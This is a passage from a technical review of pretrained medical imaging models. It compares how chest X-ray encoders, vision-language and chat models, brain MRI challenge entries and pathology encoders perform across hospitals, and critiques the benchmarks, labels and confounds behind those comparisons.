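The paper's supplement gives another reason for caution. Thirteen networks, including a ResNet-18, have average AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.51 on CheXpert findings, which is no better than guessing. This experiment is separate from the main comparison and uses a wider set of findings, but networks in other studies usually score around 0.8 on CheXpert, so an error in the data or labels seems likely. It would be worth checking the main comparison for the same error.

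*Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification* has much larger test sets. It fine-tuned a transformer (ViT-B) and a convolutional network (ConvNeXt-B) on 153,255 MIMIC-CXR images and tested them on the NIH and CheXpert collections for seven findings. Versions of each network started from ImageNet weights and from the weights of DINOv3, Meta's successor to DINOv2. Another version of the transformer started from DINOv2 weights. None of these weights came from medical images, so the experiment tests a larger and newer form of pretraining on everyday images.

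The next table gives the matched results from all three studies. The MIMIC-CXR rows are for images of 512 by 512 pixels.

| Network and pretraining | Labels → external test | Internal AUROC, ImageNet → other pretraining | External AUROC, ImageNet → other pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, NIH and CheXpert X-rays | NIH → RSNA | 0.622 for the X-ray encoder | 0.674 → 0.780 |
| ResNet-18, chest X-rays (BYOL), linear probe | NIH → CheXpert | – | 0.82 → 0.87 |
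| ResNet-18, chest X-rays (BYOL), partial fine-tuning | NIH → CheXpert | – | 0.85 → 0.88 |
| ViT-B, DINOv3 | MIMIC-CXR → NIH | 0.776 → 0.792 | 0.767 → 0.780 |
| ConvNeXt-B, DINOv3 | MIMIC-CXR → NIH | 0.786 → 0.793 | 0.770 → 0.783 |
| ViT-B, DINOv3 | MIMIC-CXR → CheXpert | 0.820 → 0.830 | 0.797 → 0.806 |
| ConvNeXt-B, DINOv3 | MIMIC-CXR → CheXpert | 0.825 → 0.833 | 0.798 → 0.807 |

DINOv3 beat ImageNet in every external test, but by about the same margin as in the internal tests. Including the tests on smaller images, its average lead was 0.7 points internally and 0.9 externally. On the logit scale, the leads were 0.046 and 0.051. Higher accuracy overall would account for nearly all of the external lead, as in result A of the earlier invented example.

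The paper describes the internal scores as results on MIMIC-CXR, yet it gives a different score for each external collection, even though the training images and the seven findings were the same. The scores may instead come from networks trained and tested on the external collections themselves. If so, the small gaps between the columns show how much accuracy a hospital loses by training with MIMIC-CXR labels instead of its own.

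Image resolution mattered as much as the starting weights. Increasing image size from 224 to 512 pixels a side raised external AUROC by 0.8 to 1.5 points. Replacing ImageNet weights with DINOv3 weights raised it by 0.5 to 0.7 points at 224 pixels and by 0.9 to 1.3 points at 512. Researchers who give a new encoder larger images than the baseline could therefore mistake a gain from resolution for a gain from pretraining.

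Two further experiments in the study showed limits to the benefits of scale. In internal tests at 512 pixels, a frozen DINOv3 encoder with 7 billion weights scored 3 to 5 points lower than the best fine-tuned network with fewer than 90 million weights. DINOv3's lead over ImageNet pretraining also depended on good labels. On VinDr-CXR, the collection from Hanoi, the transformer scored 0.903 from DINOv3 weights and 0.864 from ImageNet weights. After the researchers corrupted 40% of the training labels at random, it scored 0.779 from DINOv3 weights and 0.807 from ImageNet weights. Real labelling errors are not random, but the stronger encoder may not compensate for a hospital's poor labels.

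### RAD-DINO

RAD-DINO, from Microsoft, is one of the most widely tested chest X-ray encoders. Pérez-García, Sharma and colleagues (2024) built it by further training the ViT-B version of DINOv2 on 838,336 chest X-rays, without labels or reports (*Exploring scalable medical image encoders beyond text supervision*). CheXpert, MIMIC-CXR, ChestX-ray14 and PadChest supplied 84% of the images. The rest came from BRAX, a Brazilian collection, and from private outpatient clinics.

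The developers tested classification on VinDr-CXR, CANDID-PTX and RSNA, three collections that they call external. They froze the encoder and trained a linear probe on each collection's own labels. As in the FOCUS benchmark of retinal encoders, they did not train a classifier at one hospital and test it at another.

The VinDr-CXR results do isolate the effect of X-ray pretraining fairly well. The developers used 1,500 labelled images for training and scored the area under the precision-recall curve, averaged over seven findings, on a scale from 0 to 100:

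- DINOv2 with the same ViT-B design scored 31.6.
- DINOv2 with 1.1 billion weights, about 13 times as many, scored 33.5.
- RAD-DINO trained on X-rays from random weights scored 45.9.
- RAD-DINO trained on X-rays from DINOv2's weights scored 52.8.

So the X-rays mattered far more than the size of the network, and starting from everyday images added another 7 points. The everyday images helped most with tuberculosis (46.7 to 66.3) and pulmonary fibrosis, or scarring of the lungs (39.7 to 59.4), but they lowered the score for cardiomegaly from 73.7 to 69.9.

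Only one of RAD-DINO's main tests evaluates a trained system on data from another source, and the task is writing reports. Pérez-García and colleagues connected each frozen encoder to a language model, trained the language model on MIMIC-CXR reports, and tested the combination on MIMIC-CXR and on IU-Xray, a collection from Indiana University. Software then compared the findings in the generated reports with those in the real ones, producing F1 scores from 0 to 100, averaged over 14 findings.

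| Encoder | Pretraining images | MIMIC-CXR | IU-Xray |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 142 million everyday images | 18.6 | 12.3 |
| BioViL-T | 197,000 from MIMIC-CXR, with reports | 28.4 | 20.2 |
| RAD-DINO-Control | 197,000 from MIMIC-CXR | 31.5 | 23.8 |
| RAD-DINO | 838,000 from six sources | 31.9 | 25.5 |

RAD-DINO's lead over DINOv2 was 13.3 points internally and 13.2 externally, which again suggests a general improvement that carried over to the new source.

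The last two rows are rare evidence on the effect of scale. The two encoders share a design, a training method and an image resolution, but RAD-DINO was trained on about four times as many images. It scored 0.4 points higher than the control on MIMIC-CXR and 1.7 points higher on IU-Xray. The larger lead on IU-Xray is consistent with images from more hospitals helping at new ones, but RAD-DINO's confidence interval there (23.0 to 28.0) includes the control's score. On a different measure of clinical content, the control did slightly worse on MIMIC-CXR (22.4 against 22.8), and the two encoders tied on IU-Xray at 26.2. The experiment doesn't settle whether the extra images made the encoder more robust.

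It also can't separate the effect of the number of images from the effect of their variety. When the developers added images in stages, VinDr-CXR scores kept rising. They credit part of the increase to PadChest, which includes more outpatients, and not just to the larger number of images. When trained only on MIMIC-CXR images, RAD-DINO did about as well as MRM, an encoder trained on MIMIC-CXR images and reports, which scored 51.3. The other 640,000 images therefore seem to have added only a point or two.

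### Independent tests of RAD-DINO

Later tests by other groups often use images from RAD-DINO's pretraining sources. The public version of RAD-DINO was pretrained on 368,960 images from MIMIC-CXR and 223,648 from CheXpert. *CANDOR* (2026), which tests whether an encoder places images with the same finding near each other, ranked RAD-DINO first among three chest encoders on these two collections. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) used RAD-DINO as its image-only reference on both collections, and trained and tested each classifier within a single collection.

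In *Multi Anatomy X-Ray Foundation Model*, Singla, Koos and colleagues at GE HealthCare (2025) trained two encoders from scratch on private images from 12 clinical sites in four countries. They trained XR-0 on 1.15 million X-rays from across the body and CXR-0 on only the chest images among them. They then compared both with DINOv2 and RAD-DINO by training small classifiers on frozen features. All four encoders used the same ViT-B design. CXR-0 had the highest AUROC on CheXpert, 0.853, even though RAD-DINO's pretraining data included CheXpert images and CXR-0's did not. RAD-DINO did best on a private set of pneumothorax cases.

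Singla and colleagues compared two encoders without using a classifier. For each query X-ray, they retrieved the five images with the most similar embeddings and counted how many shared its label. For diseases in CheXpert, 33.8% of the retrieved images matched with RAD-DINO and 23.8% with CXR-0. For the direction of the X-ray beam in GE's private images, CXR-0 reached 92.7% and RAD-DINO 87.0%. Each encoder outperformed the other on images from a source it had pretrained on. The researchers think RAD-DINO's use of CheXpert probably explains its lead there, but the two tasks also differ, so the sources may not explain the whole reversal.

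The next table shows what the comparisons so far hold constant.

| Comparison | Same architecture | Same image resolution | Same amount of pretraining data | Labels and test from different collections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, chest X-rays or ImageNet only | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| DINOv3 or ImageNet | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| RAD-DINO or DINOv2 ViT-B, on VinDr-CXR | Yes | Yes | No | No |
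| RAD-DINO or its MIMIC-CXR control, writing reports | Yes | Yes | No, by design | Yes |
| RAD-DINO or BiomedCLIP, writing reports | Nearly | No, 518 or 224 pixels | No | Yes |

None of these comparisons keeps the amount of data fixed while changing only the kind of image or the number of hospitals. BiomedCLIP, an encoder trained on 15 million images and captions from medical articles, scored 24.9 for report writing on MIMIC-CXR and only 7.1 on IU-Xray, a far larger drop than RAD-DINO's. But the two encoders differ in image resolution, data and training method, so the larger drop can't be attributed to any one of these.

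### Ark+, EVA-X and CXR Foundation

There is even less evidence that isolates the effect of pretraining in other large chest encoders. EVA-X learned from MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert and ChestX-ray14 by predicting the features of hidden parts of an image. *Chest X-ray Foundation Model with Global and Local Representations Integration* (2025) compared EVA-X and RAD-DINO with a new encoder, CheXFound, using linear probes on five tasks, and CheXFound did best on all five. CheXFound is a larger transformer than RAD-DINO and learned from a different collection of about a million X-rays, so its lead could come from size, data or training. One of the five tasks used CheXpert, which was also in the pretraining data of EVA-X and RAD-DINO.

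In *Advancing human-centric AI for robust X-ray analysis through holistic self-supervised learning*, Moutakanni, Bojanowski and colleagues (2024) trained Meta's RayDINO encoder on 873,000 chest X-rays. They report that it generalises better to unseen populations than earlier models. They tested the encoder with small task-specific adapters, so the result applies to the encoder and adapters together.

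*A fully open AI foundation model applied to chest radiography* (Ma, Pang and colleagues, 2025) instead trains its model, Ark+, on many chest X-ray datasets with expert labels, building on an earlier model from *Foundation Ark* (2023). Jianming Liang, one of Ark+'s developers, told ASU News that training without labels would "throw out the most valuable information from the datasets" (*AI gives a helping hand to X-ray diagnoses*, 2025).

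The labels could help Ark+ learn signs of disease that self-supervision misses. But pretraining with labels also risks teaching the model to associate a hospital with a disease, a risk that unlabelled pretraining avoids. To show which effect is larger, a comparison of Ark+ with a self-supervised encoder would need to use the same images and network for both.

Google's CXR Foundation also used labels. According to *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models*, Google pretrained it on everyday images and then on more than 800,000 chest X-rays from India and the United States. The second round used a contrastive method to separate normal from abnormal images, with labels that software had extracted from reports. Google offered the encoder through an online interface that returned only features, so outside researchers could not fine-tune it.

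This restriction affects comparisons. The study compared a classifier built on CXR Foundation's fixed features with a DenseNet-121 that was pretrained on everyday images and then trained on CheXpert, where all of its weights could be updated. Its main question was how the two performed for different groups of patients. The networks differ in architecture, pretraining data and how much of each could be adapted, so a difference in accuracy would not measure the value of pretraining.

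*Benchmarking CXR Foundation Models With Publicly Available MIMIC-CXR and NIH-CXR14 Datasets* (2025) removed one of these differences by using the same preprocessing and classifiers for CXR Foundation and MedImageInsight, a Microsoft encoder. This makes it a fair comparison of the two, but it did not test a version of either encoder without the medical pretraining.

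## Vision-language models and general multimodal models without local training

Unlike the chest X-ray encoders above, vision-language models can use a written description of the disease instead of labelled images. A hospital with no labels could therefore use one immediately, but the model's accuracy there would depend on its pretraining and on how the user words the request.

### From two phrases to a score

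CheXzero, from Stanford and Harvard, is a chest X-ray model of the same type as CLIP. Tiu, Talius and colleagues (2022), in *Expert-level detection of pathologies from unannotated chest X-ray images via self-supervised learning*, started from CLIP's weights and continued training on MIMIC-CXR, matching X-rays with the summary sections of their radiology reports. Scoring a new X-ray for pneumonia takes four steps:

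1. The image encoder turns the X-ray into an embedding.
2. The text encoder turns "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia" into two more embeddings.
3. The software measures how similar the X-ray's embedding is to each of these.
4. A softmax function converts the two similarities into probabilities that add up to 1, and the probability for "pneumonia" is the score.

If *s*₁ is the similarity to "pneumonia" and *s*₀ the similarity to "no pneumonia", then

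score = exp(*s*₁) / (exp(*s*₁) + exp(*s*₀)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*s*₁ − *s*₀)))

With similarities of 2.0 and 1.2, for example, the score is 0.69. CheXzero averages the scores from ten versions of the model saved during training. CLIP normally scores all the classes against each other, which works for a photograph of one object. A patient can have several diseases at once, so CheXzero gives each disease its own pair of phrases.

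The classification depends only on the difference between the X-ray's similarity to "pneumonia" and its similarity to "no pneumonia". Each similarity is a dot product between embeddings of fixed length, so the difference equals the dot product of the X-ray's embedding and (embedding of "pneumonia" − embedding of "no pneumonia"). This is a linear classifier, like a linear probe, but its weights come from the text prompts instead of local labels, so changing the wording changes the classifier.

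Chat models such as MedGemma instead use an image encoder to convert the X-ray into a sequence of embeddings, which a language model processes together with a written question. The language model generates its answer one piece of text at a time, computing a probability for every possible next piece. The user usually sees only a "yes" or "no", so researchers report accuracy or F1 instead of AUROC. Without a score, a hospital cannot lower the threshold when the model misses too much disease, as it could with a CLIP-style model. Researchers who can access the probabilities can use the probability of "yes" as a score, as the FOCUS benchmark did for retinal photographs.

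### Shortcuts from the pretraining reports

Without local training, a model cannot learn shortcuts from a hospital's own labels, such as linking a scanner to disease because it mostly images sick patients. But it can learn them from the reports used in pretraining, which work much like labels. Suppose the sickest patients at the pretraining hospital are X-rayed in bed with a portable machine, and their reports mention pneumonia more often. Training would then move the embedding of "pneumonia" closer to those of portable X-rays, and the model would use this shortcut at every hospital.

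CheXzero's embeddings contain information that could support shortcuts. Using only prompts, a version trained on full reports distinguished male from female patients with an AUROC of 0.936, and front-to-back from back-to-front X-ray beams with an AUROC of 0.799. These results do not show that the model uses sex or beam direction to detect pneumonia.

### CheXzero's original results

Tiu and colleagues tested CheXzero on 500 CheXpert images and 39,053 images from the Spanish PadChest collection. The table shows CheXzero's AUROC alongside scores from an earlier study of CheXNet, a supervised network trained on PadChest labels.

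| Finding | CheXzero, CheXpert | CheXzero, PadChest | CheXNet, PadChest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis | 0.816 | 0.798 | 0.794 |
| Cardiomegaly | 0.906 | 0.898 | 0.908 |
| Consolidation | 0.892 | 0.871 | 0.840 |
| Edema | 0.897 | 0.961 | 0.939 |
| Pleural effusion | 0.932 | 0.958 | – |
| Pneumonia | – | 0.789 | 0.806 |
| Lung lesion | – | 0.651 | 0.707 |
| Pneumothorax | – | 0.766 | 0.873 |
| No finding | – | 0.755 | 0.871 |

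In 2022, CheXzero averaged 0.889 on CheXpert, close to the 0.902 of a DenseNet-121 trained on CheXpert labels. At fixed thresholds, its MCC was 0.523, compared with an average of 0.530 for three radiologists. On PadChest, CheXzero averaged 0.811 over the eight findings with a CheXNet score, while CheXNet averaged 0.842. Local labels therefore still gave an advantage, mostly in detecting pneumothorax and recognising normal X-rays.

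CheXzero did about equally well at the two outside institutions on the five findings labelled in both datasets, averaging 0.889 on CheXpert and 0.897 on PadChest. PadChest is the more independent test, because Tiu and colleagues used labelled CheXpert validation images to choose the training settings, the ten saved versions of the model and the thresholds. They did not report a score on MIMIC-CXR, the training dataset, so readers cannot calculate how much accuracy the model lost outside its training hospital.

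They conclude that site-specific biases do not prevent accurate predictions at other hospitals. The scores support this only for biases that differ between hospitals, because external tests can miss shortcuts that the hospitals share, as DeGrave and colleagues warned.

### Near-chance scores in August 2026

In August 2026, Bouaziz and colleagues reported that CheXzero and a similar model, CXR-CLIP, had mean AUROCs of 0.56 and 0.58 over five labels when run on CheXpert without retraining. CheXzero had scored much higher, 0.889, on images from the same collection, so a change of hospital cannot explain the difference.

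Other recent tests also make 0.56 look anomalous. *AlphaRAD* (You, Gao and McIntosh, 2026) reports 0.746 for CheXzero on CheXpert, averaged over 14 findings, and *ProtoCLIP* (2026) reports 0.85 for the same model on pneumothorax, using different data. CXR-CLIP has fewer results to compare. *MedProbCLIP* (2026) reports that its accuracy on MIMIC-CXR is about 66%, which cannot be converted to an AUROC.

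Differences in the labels probably account for some of the gap. Tiu and colleagues used labels agreed by radiologists, while Bouaziz and colleagues counted findings marked "uncertain" as absent. If labelling errors are unrelated to how an X-ray looks, then

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (true AUROC − 0.5) × (1 − *a* − *b*)

where *a* is the share of "positive" images that are really negative and *b* is the share of "negative" images that really show the disease. With *a* at 20% and *b* at 10%, a true AUROC of 0.889 would still measure 0.77. To bring it down to 0.56, *a* and *b* would have to add up to 0.85, and labels assigned at random would give 1. Counting uncertain findings as absent is unlikely to do that much damage alone.

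The preprocessing also differed. For CheXzero's training, Tiu and colleagues padded the X-rays with black borders and standardised brightness using the average and spread of the training images. Bouaziz and colleagues stretched each X-ray to a square and standardised brightness with other constants. Either change could make the images less like those the encoder was trained on. Bouaziz and colleagues do not state their prompts, which could matter too, although You and colleagues used one sentence template for nearly all their models and still got 0.746.

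The strongest sign of a pipeline fault is that the 13 near-chance networks mentioned earlier come from the same supplement, so one fault in a shared pipeline could explain all of these scores. CXR-CLIP's pretraining may have included CheXpert, which would make its score of 0.58 even harder to explain. Bouaziz and colleagues offer the two scores only as context for their main experiments. Running the same code on MIMIC-CXR, CheXzero's training source, would help identify the cause, because a CheXzero score near 0.56 there would suggest a pipeline fault.

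Tiu and colleagues measured a score of 0.534 on CheXpert for GLoRIA, an older vision-language model, but *SentZero* (Yoon, Lee and colleagues, 2026) lists it at 0.750 on the same dataset.

### Different scores at the same hospital

Even without errors, a zero-shot score can change greatly while the hospital stays the same. In tests by You and colleagues, CheXzero had an AUROC of 0.859 for pneumonia on the RSNA images and an average of 0.657 over 14 findings on ChestX-ray14, although both sets of X-rays come from the NIH. The choice of findings, labels and images changed the score by 0.20, far more than most losses between hospitals reported so far.

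The same problem affects comparisons between hospitals. CARZero, a newer model that links individual sentences to regions of the X-ray, scored 0.901 on CheXpert and 0.810 on PadChest. The CheXpert test covers 14 findings and the PadChest test 192, many of them rare, so the 9-point gap is weak evidence of a loss in Spain. CheXzero's results on the five shared findings are better evidence, and they show no such loss.

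Rankings also change between collections, so a developer who tests on only one may choose a model that does worse on the others. Yoon and colleagues report that CARZero scored highest on CheXpert, at 0.923 against 0.904 for their own model, SentZero. SentZero, which uses RAD-DINO as its image encoder, scored highest on all four other collections, including PadChest (0.861 against 0.810) and the Indiana collection (0.889 against 0.838).

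### How much the wording matters

*Beyond the Prompt* (Fay, Delbrouck and colleagues, 2026) tested prompts for detecting pneumonia in adults and children with MedImageInsight, Microsoft's encoder. The choice of prompt changed MCC by up to 46% and the share of pneumonia cases detected by up to 56%. These changes occurred on in-domain datasets, which resemble the model's training data, so they can occur without moving the model to a new hospital.

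Fay and colleagues reduced this dependence on wording by combining embeddings of both text and images instead of relying on one prompt. Each wording gives the classifier slightly different weights, and combining several reduces the effect of a bad one. The largest gains over fine-tuning and linear probes were 43% in MCC for adults and 35% for children, in settings where those methods had few labelled images to learn from.

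MedSigLIP, the encoder inside Google's MedGemma, also averages the embeddings of several prompts when several are available. According to the *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025), Google made it by adapting a general encoder with 400 million weights, using more than 33 million medical images paired with text. Its zero-shot AUROC averaged 0.844 across 13 CheXpert findings, compared with 0.824 for Google's older CXR Foundation. Scores for individual findings ranged from 0.650 for less common changes in the lining of the lungs to 0.931 for lung opacity.

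On the five findings that Tiu and colleagues used, MedSigLIP averages 0.885, almost the same as CheXzero's 0.889 three years earlier. The test sets differ slightly, with 518 and 500 images. Scale may have helped so little because about 32.6 million of MedSigLIP's medical training images were small patches from pathology slides. MIMIC-CXR was the only source of chest X-rays for both models.

Google also compared MedSigLIP's zero-shot scores with those of linear probes trained on labels, using the same embeddings. The probes raised AUROC from 0.759 to 0.857 for grading diabetic retinopathy, from 0.851 to 0.881 for skin conditions, and from 0.870 to 0.878 on average for pathology. Text prompts alone therefore did not make full use of what the encoder had learned. The retinal gain was the largest, even though pretraining had already included 199,258 images and labels from the same screening programme.

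### Do the models find the right part of the image?

A model may answer correctly without having found the disease. *XBENCH* (Luo, Shu and colleagues, 2025) tested seven CLIP-style models using heat maps that show which parts of each X-ray best matched the name of the disease. A map counted as a hit when its highest point fell inside the area radiologists had marked. The table gives the percentage of hits, averaged over findings.

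| Model | RSNA, pneumonia | NIH, 8 findings | VinDr-CXR, 21 findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 7.4 | 7.4 | 2.5 |
| BiomedCLIP | 12.6 | 9.1 | 4.0 |
| MAVL | 29.3 | 31.3 | 15.9 |
| MedKLIP | 42.8 | 40.1 | 23.7 |
| KAD | 70.1 | 43.6 | 18.4 |
| DeViDe | 70.8 | 49.2 | 21.5 |
| CARZero | 83.7 | 61.6 | 39.1 |

The five models pretrained specifically on chest X-rays did far better than the other two. BiomedCLIP's medical pretraining gave it only a small advantage over the general CLIP. For this task, pretraining on X-rays matched with radiology reports seems to help more than pretraining on a larger mixed collection.

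Every model had a lower hit rate on VinDr-CXR, the Hanoi collection, than on the NIH images, but the Hanoi test includes more findings, some of them very small. Cardiomegaly is in both tests and allows a fairer comparison. CARZero's hit rate for it fell from 99.3% on the NIH images to 76.3% on the Hanoi images, while DeViDe's fell only from 91.8% to 88.3%. This could be a real difference in robustness, although the two groups of radiologists may have marked enlarged hearts differently.

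Across the seven models, those with a higher AUROC also tended to have more hits (R² was 0.92). The link is weaker for individual diseases. On a collection of pneumothorax images, CARZero's heat maps had a hit rate of only 5.6%, yet You et al. measured an AUROC of 0.924 for the model on images from the same source. CARZero may be relying on something other than the air around the lung, or its heat maps may be too coarse to mark such a thin region.

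### General chat models

The MedGemma report compares MedGemma with general chat models from 2025, including Google's Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3. Each model had to detect whether an X-ray showed any of five findings. The table gives F1 scores on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | MIMIC-CXR, uncertain or missing labels left out | MIMIC-CXR, uncertain or missing labels counted as negative | CheXpert |
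|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 4B | 88.9 | 40.5 | 48.1 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 81.2 | 26.7 | 32.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.7 | 25.0 | 26.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 81.0 | 32.2 | 37.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.8 | 31.9 | 37.0 |
| o3 | – | – | 40.9 |

The two MIMIC-CXR columns come from the same hospital, yet MedGemma's score in the first is more than double its score in the second. The first column leaves out uncertain and missing labels, which removes many difficult or negative cases and raises F1. Radiologists had also reviewed its labels. MedGemma therefore appears to lose 41 points at a new hospital if its CheXpert score is compared with the first column, but to gain 8 if it is compared with the second.

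MedGemma 4B and Gemma 3 4B have the same design, so the gap between them shows what medical training adds. In the second column, MedGemma led by 13.8 F1 points on MIMIC-CXR, which was in its training data, and by 15.5 on CheXpert, which was not. On the logit scale, the leads are 0.63 and 0.65. The comparison is rough because F1 depends on how common each finding is, but it resembles result A in the earlier invented example, where the better model keeps its advantage on new data.

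Local training helped MedGemma most on unfamiliar tasks. Its F1 for pneumothorax on an external dataset rose from 59.7 to 71.5 after fine-tuning, close to a specialist model's 72.5. For classifying patches of colorectal tissue, F1 rose from 32.8 to 94.5. The low starting score may reflect that the model had not learned how to answer the question, rather than a failure to cope with another laboratory's slides.

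#### Newer models and hospital data

Data privacy limits tests of commercial models on hospital images. For that reason, Google did not run o3 on MIMIC-CXR, and many hospitals would have similar concerns about sending scans to an outside company. Models that researchers can run on their own computers avoid this problem.

*Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (June 2026) tests five such models on 2,548 yes-or-no questions based on MIMIC-CXR. It also tests a text-only version of MedGemma that receives the question without the X-ray. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so a model that always gives the same answer scores 50%.

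| Model | Accuracy, all questions | Balanced accuracy, questions that need the image |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | 68.8% | 63.4% |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 65.0% | 61.0% |
| MedGemma 1.5 4B | 58.2% | 57.4% |
| MedGemma 27B, text only | 55.3% | 53.0% |
| LLaVA-Med 7B | 47.9% | 50.0% |
| Mistral Small 4 119B | 46.6% | 48.9% |

The text-only model had higher overall accuracy than two models that received the X-ray. It reached 91.8% on one group of questions, where every finding was present, because it nearly always answered "yes". LLaVA-Med answered "yes" to every question and ignored the image on CheXpert too. A model that always gives the same answer has a balanced accuracy of 50% at every hospital, so it shows no loss between them.

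A specialist classifier built on RAD-DINO features did better than any of the chat models. Its balanced accuracy was 68.5% on the 1,852 questions about whether a finding was present, compared with 62.3% for Qwen3-VL. On a balanced set of 200 cases, two radiologists scored 86% and 82%, while the automated systems scored between 50% and 73%.

Commercial models do better when they can use more than a single image. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) compares the diagnoses of ten models with those made by hospital wards. On the 195 cases that every model completed, GPT-5.1 and the large Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3 models ranked highest, and all the models scored about as well as the ward. But the study also used radiology reports, so its scores do not measure scan reading alone. Lower-resolution material reduced the mean diagnostic score of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 3.28 to 2.90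 but did not affect that of Claude 4.1 Opus.

General models can also beat medical ones. In *X-PCR* (2026), a test of step-by-step diagnosis from eye images, GPT-5 answered 76.2% of questions correctly and MedGemma 27B answered 65.2%. GPT-5 completed the full chain of reasoning in only about a quarter of cases. The study included just 58 cases collected from hospitals, too few to compare performance between sites.

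*Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) tests the newer models Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5 on 1,000 image questions from four existing benchmarks. It does not compare them with a specialist classifier. A hospital choosing between a commercial model and a specialist classifier would need a test of both on the same unpublished X-rays from several hospitals, and none of these studies provides one.

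## Tests on unseen centres in pathology and brain MRI

Some of the results most favourable to pretraining come from brain MRI and from pathology, where models analyse digitised slides of stained tissue. In both fields, researchers have trained models on patients from one place and tested them on patients from another. The pretrained models have usually performed better, but how much of that advantage is due to pretraining depends on which models they were compared with.

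### The FOMO25 brain MRI challenge

*Towards Brain MRI Foundation Models for the Clinic* (Munk, Cerri and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of FOMO25, a 2025 competition that tested models on scans from routine hospital care. The organisers gave the teams 60,529 unlabelled brain scans from 16 public sources. Method Track teams could pretrain only on these scans, while Open Track teams could use any data. The organisers evaluated 19 pretrained models.

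Each team fine-tuned its model for three tasks, with very few labelled cases:

- detecting an infarct, an area of brain tissue that has died from lack of blood (21 cases from India)
- outlining a meningioma, a tumour of the membranes around the brain (23 cases from India)
- estimating a person's age from a scan (200 cases from Boston)

All the test scans came from hospitals in Denmark, with 320 cases for infarcts, 107 for meningiomas and 800 for age.

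For comparison, the organisers trained two sets of supervised networks from scratch, one on the same Indian and Boston cases that the teams used and the other on separate Danish cases, which avoided a change of country between training and testing. The table compares both with the best Method Track model for each task. The supervised scores are calculated from the differences that the organisers report.

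| Task | Measure | Supervised, India or Boston | Supervised, Denmark | Best pretrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infarct | AUROC | 0.579 | 0.684 | 0.789 |
| Meningioma | Dice | 0.089 | 0.244 | 0.261 |
| Age | Average error in years | 16.8 | 13.1 | 11.0 |

A different pretrained model won each task, and each winner beat the Danish-trained network without training on any Danish labels. The winner on infarcts had a Dice score of 0.003 on meningiomas, so it found almost none of the tumour tissue. FOMO2JOMO, which won the Method Track, beat the Danish-trained networks on infarcts and age but scored only 0.095 on meningiomas. It was the only entry to rank significantly above those networks overall.

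The Danish-trained networks were also weak baselines, because they were trained on only 80 cases for infarct, 25 for meningioma and 200 for age. On age, the Danish-trained network did little better than guessing the mean for every patient. The Danish test patients had a mean age of 48.7 years and a standard deviation of 17.0. If their ages are roughly normally distributed, guessing 48.7 for every patient would give an average error of about 0.8 × 17.0 = 13.6 years, compared with the network's 13.1. Guessing 61.9, the mean age of the Boston patients, would give an average error of about 17.4 years, close to the Boston-trained network's 16.8.

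Pretraining did not always improve performance either. In the organisers' combined ranking, 16 of the 19 pretrained models ranked above the networks trained from scratch on the same cases. But on meningiomas, 11 of the 19 had a lower Dice score than nnU-Net, the standard segmentation network used as the baseline.

#### How much came from fine-tuning

The teams' scores reflect their fine-tuning as well as their pretraining. Two Method Track teams, MIPLAB and biopet, appear to have started from the same pretrained network, which the organisers supplied. MIPLAB gradually retrained the encoder and corrected for systematic errors in the predicted ages, while biopet kept the encoder frozen. MIPLAB's average error on age was 11.5 years and biopet's was 18.2 years. This 6.7-year gap is larger than the best Method Track model's 5.8-year lead over the Boston-trained network.

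Teams could also submit as many versions as they liked for scoring on the Danish validation cases. A hospital could not tune a model this way without labelling some of its own scans. Munk and colleagues acknowledge that the design cannot separate the effects of pretraining from those of fine-tuning. Rerunning each team's pipeline from random weights would have separated them.

The challenge also has no internal test on Indian or Boston patients. It shows that pretrained models can do better after a change of country when labels are scarce, but not whether they lose less accuracy than other models.

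#### Larger models and more labels

Larger models and longer pretraining brought no reliable benefit. The best infarct model had 6 million weights, while a transformer with 500 million finished eighth of ten in the Method Track. Curia, pretrained on a private archive of 228 million CT and MRI files, finished sixth of nine in the Open Track, though it may also have been held back by processing scans as 2D slices and keeping its encoder frozen.

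A team at the German Cancer Research Center made a cleaner comparison by entering the same network, with the same training recipe, in both tracks. It pretrained one version on the organisers' 60,529 scans and the other on OpenMind, a collection of 114,570. With OpenMind, the Dice score on meningiomas rose from 0.171 to 0.252, AUROC on infarcts stayed at 0.569, and the error on age rose slightly, from 13.3 to 13.7 years. OpenMind also differs in content from the organisers' scans, so its size may not explain the gain on meningiomas.

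Supervised training produced the best result on age. For the Open Track, the FOMO2JOMO team used BrainAgeNeXt, a network trained on scans of 8,838 people of known age from 33 datasets. Its average error was 6.8 years, compared with 11.0 for the best self-supervised model. Fine-tuning on the Boston cases brought no improvement, so the team only subtracted a constant from the network's predictions. The same network transferred poorly to the other tasks, with an AUROC of 0.625 on infarcts and a Dice score of 0.039 on meningiomas. Self-supervised pretraining therefore seems most useful for tasks where nobody has a large, varied set of labels.

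### Altered slides and dissimilar tissue

Pathology has many more pretrained encoders to compare. A digitised slide is too large for a network to process at once, so software cuts it into small patches, and an encoder turns each patch into an embedding.

In *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle*, Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (2026) tested twelve pathology encoders and two ResNets on four collections of patches. They froze each encoder and trained a linear probe to recognise cancer. They then altered the test patches in eleven ways, including changes to noise, brightness, staining, blur and rotation.

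For each type of alteration, the researchers set a limit on its strength, and software searched within that limit for the version that most increased the model's error. They repeated this at several strengths and averaged the results into a Perturbation Performance Index:

PPI = (AUROC at strength 1 + … + AUROC at strength *L*) / *L*

Pixel-level changes such as noise, brightness and image compression did the most harm, with indices of about 0.4 to 0.6. Staining changes gave about 0.6 to 0.75, and geometric changes such as rotation and cropping about 0.8 to 1. The pathology encoders generally did better than the ResNets.

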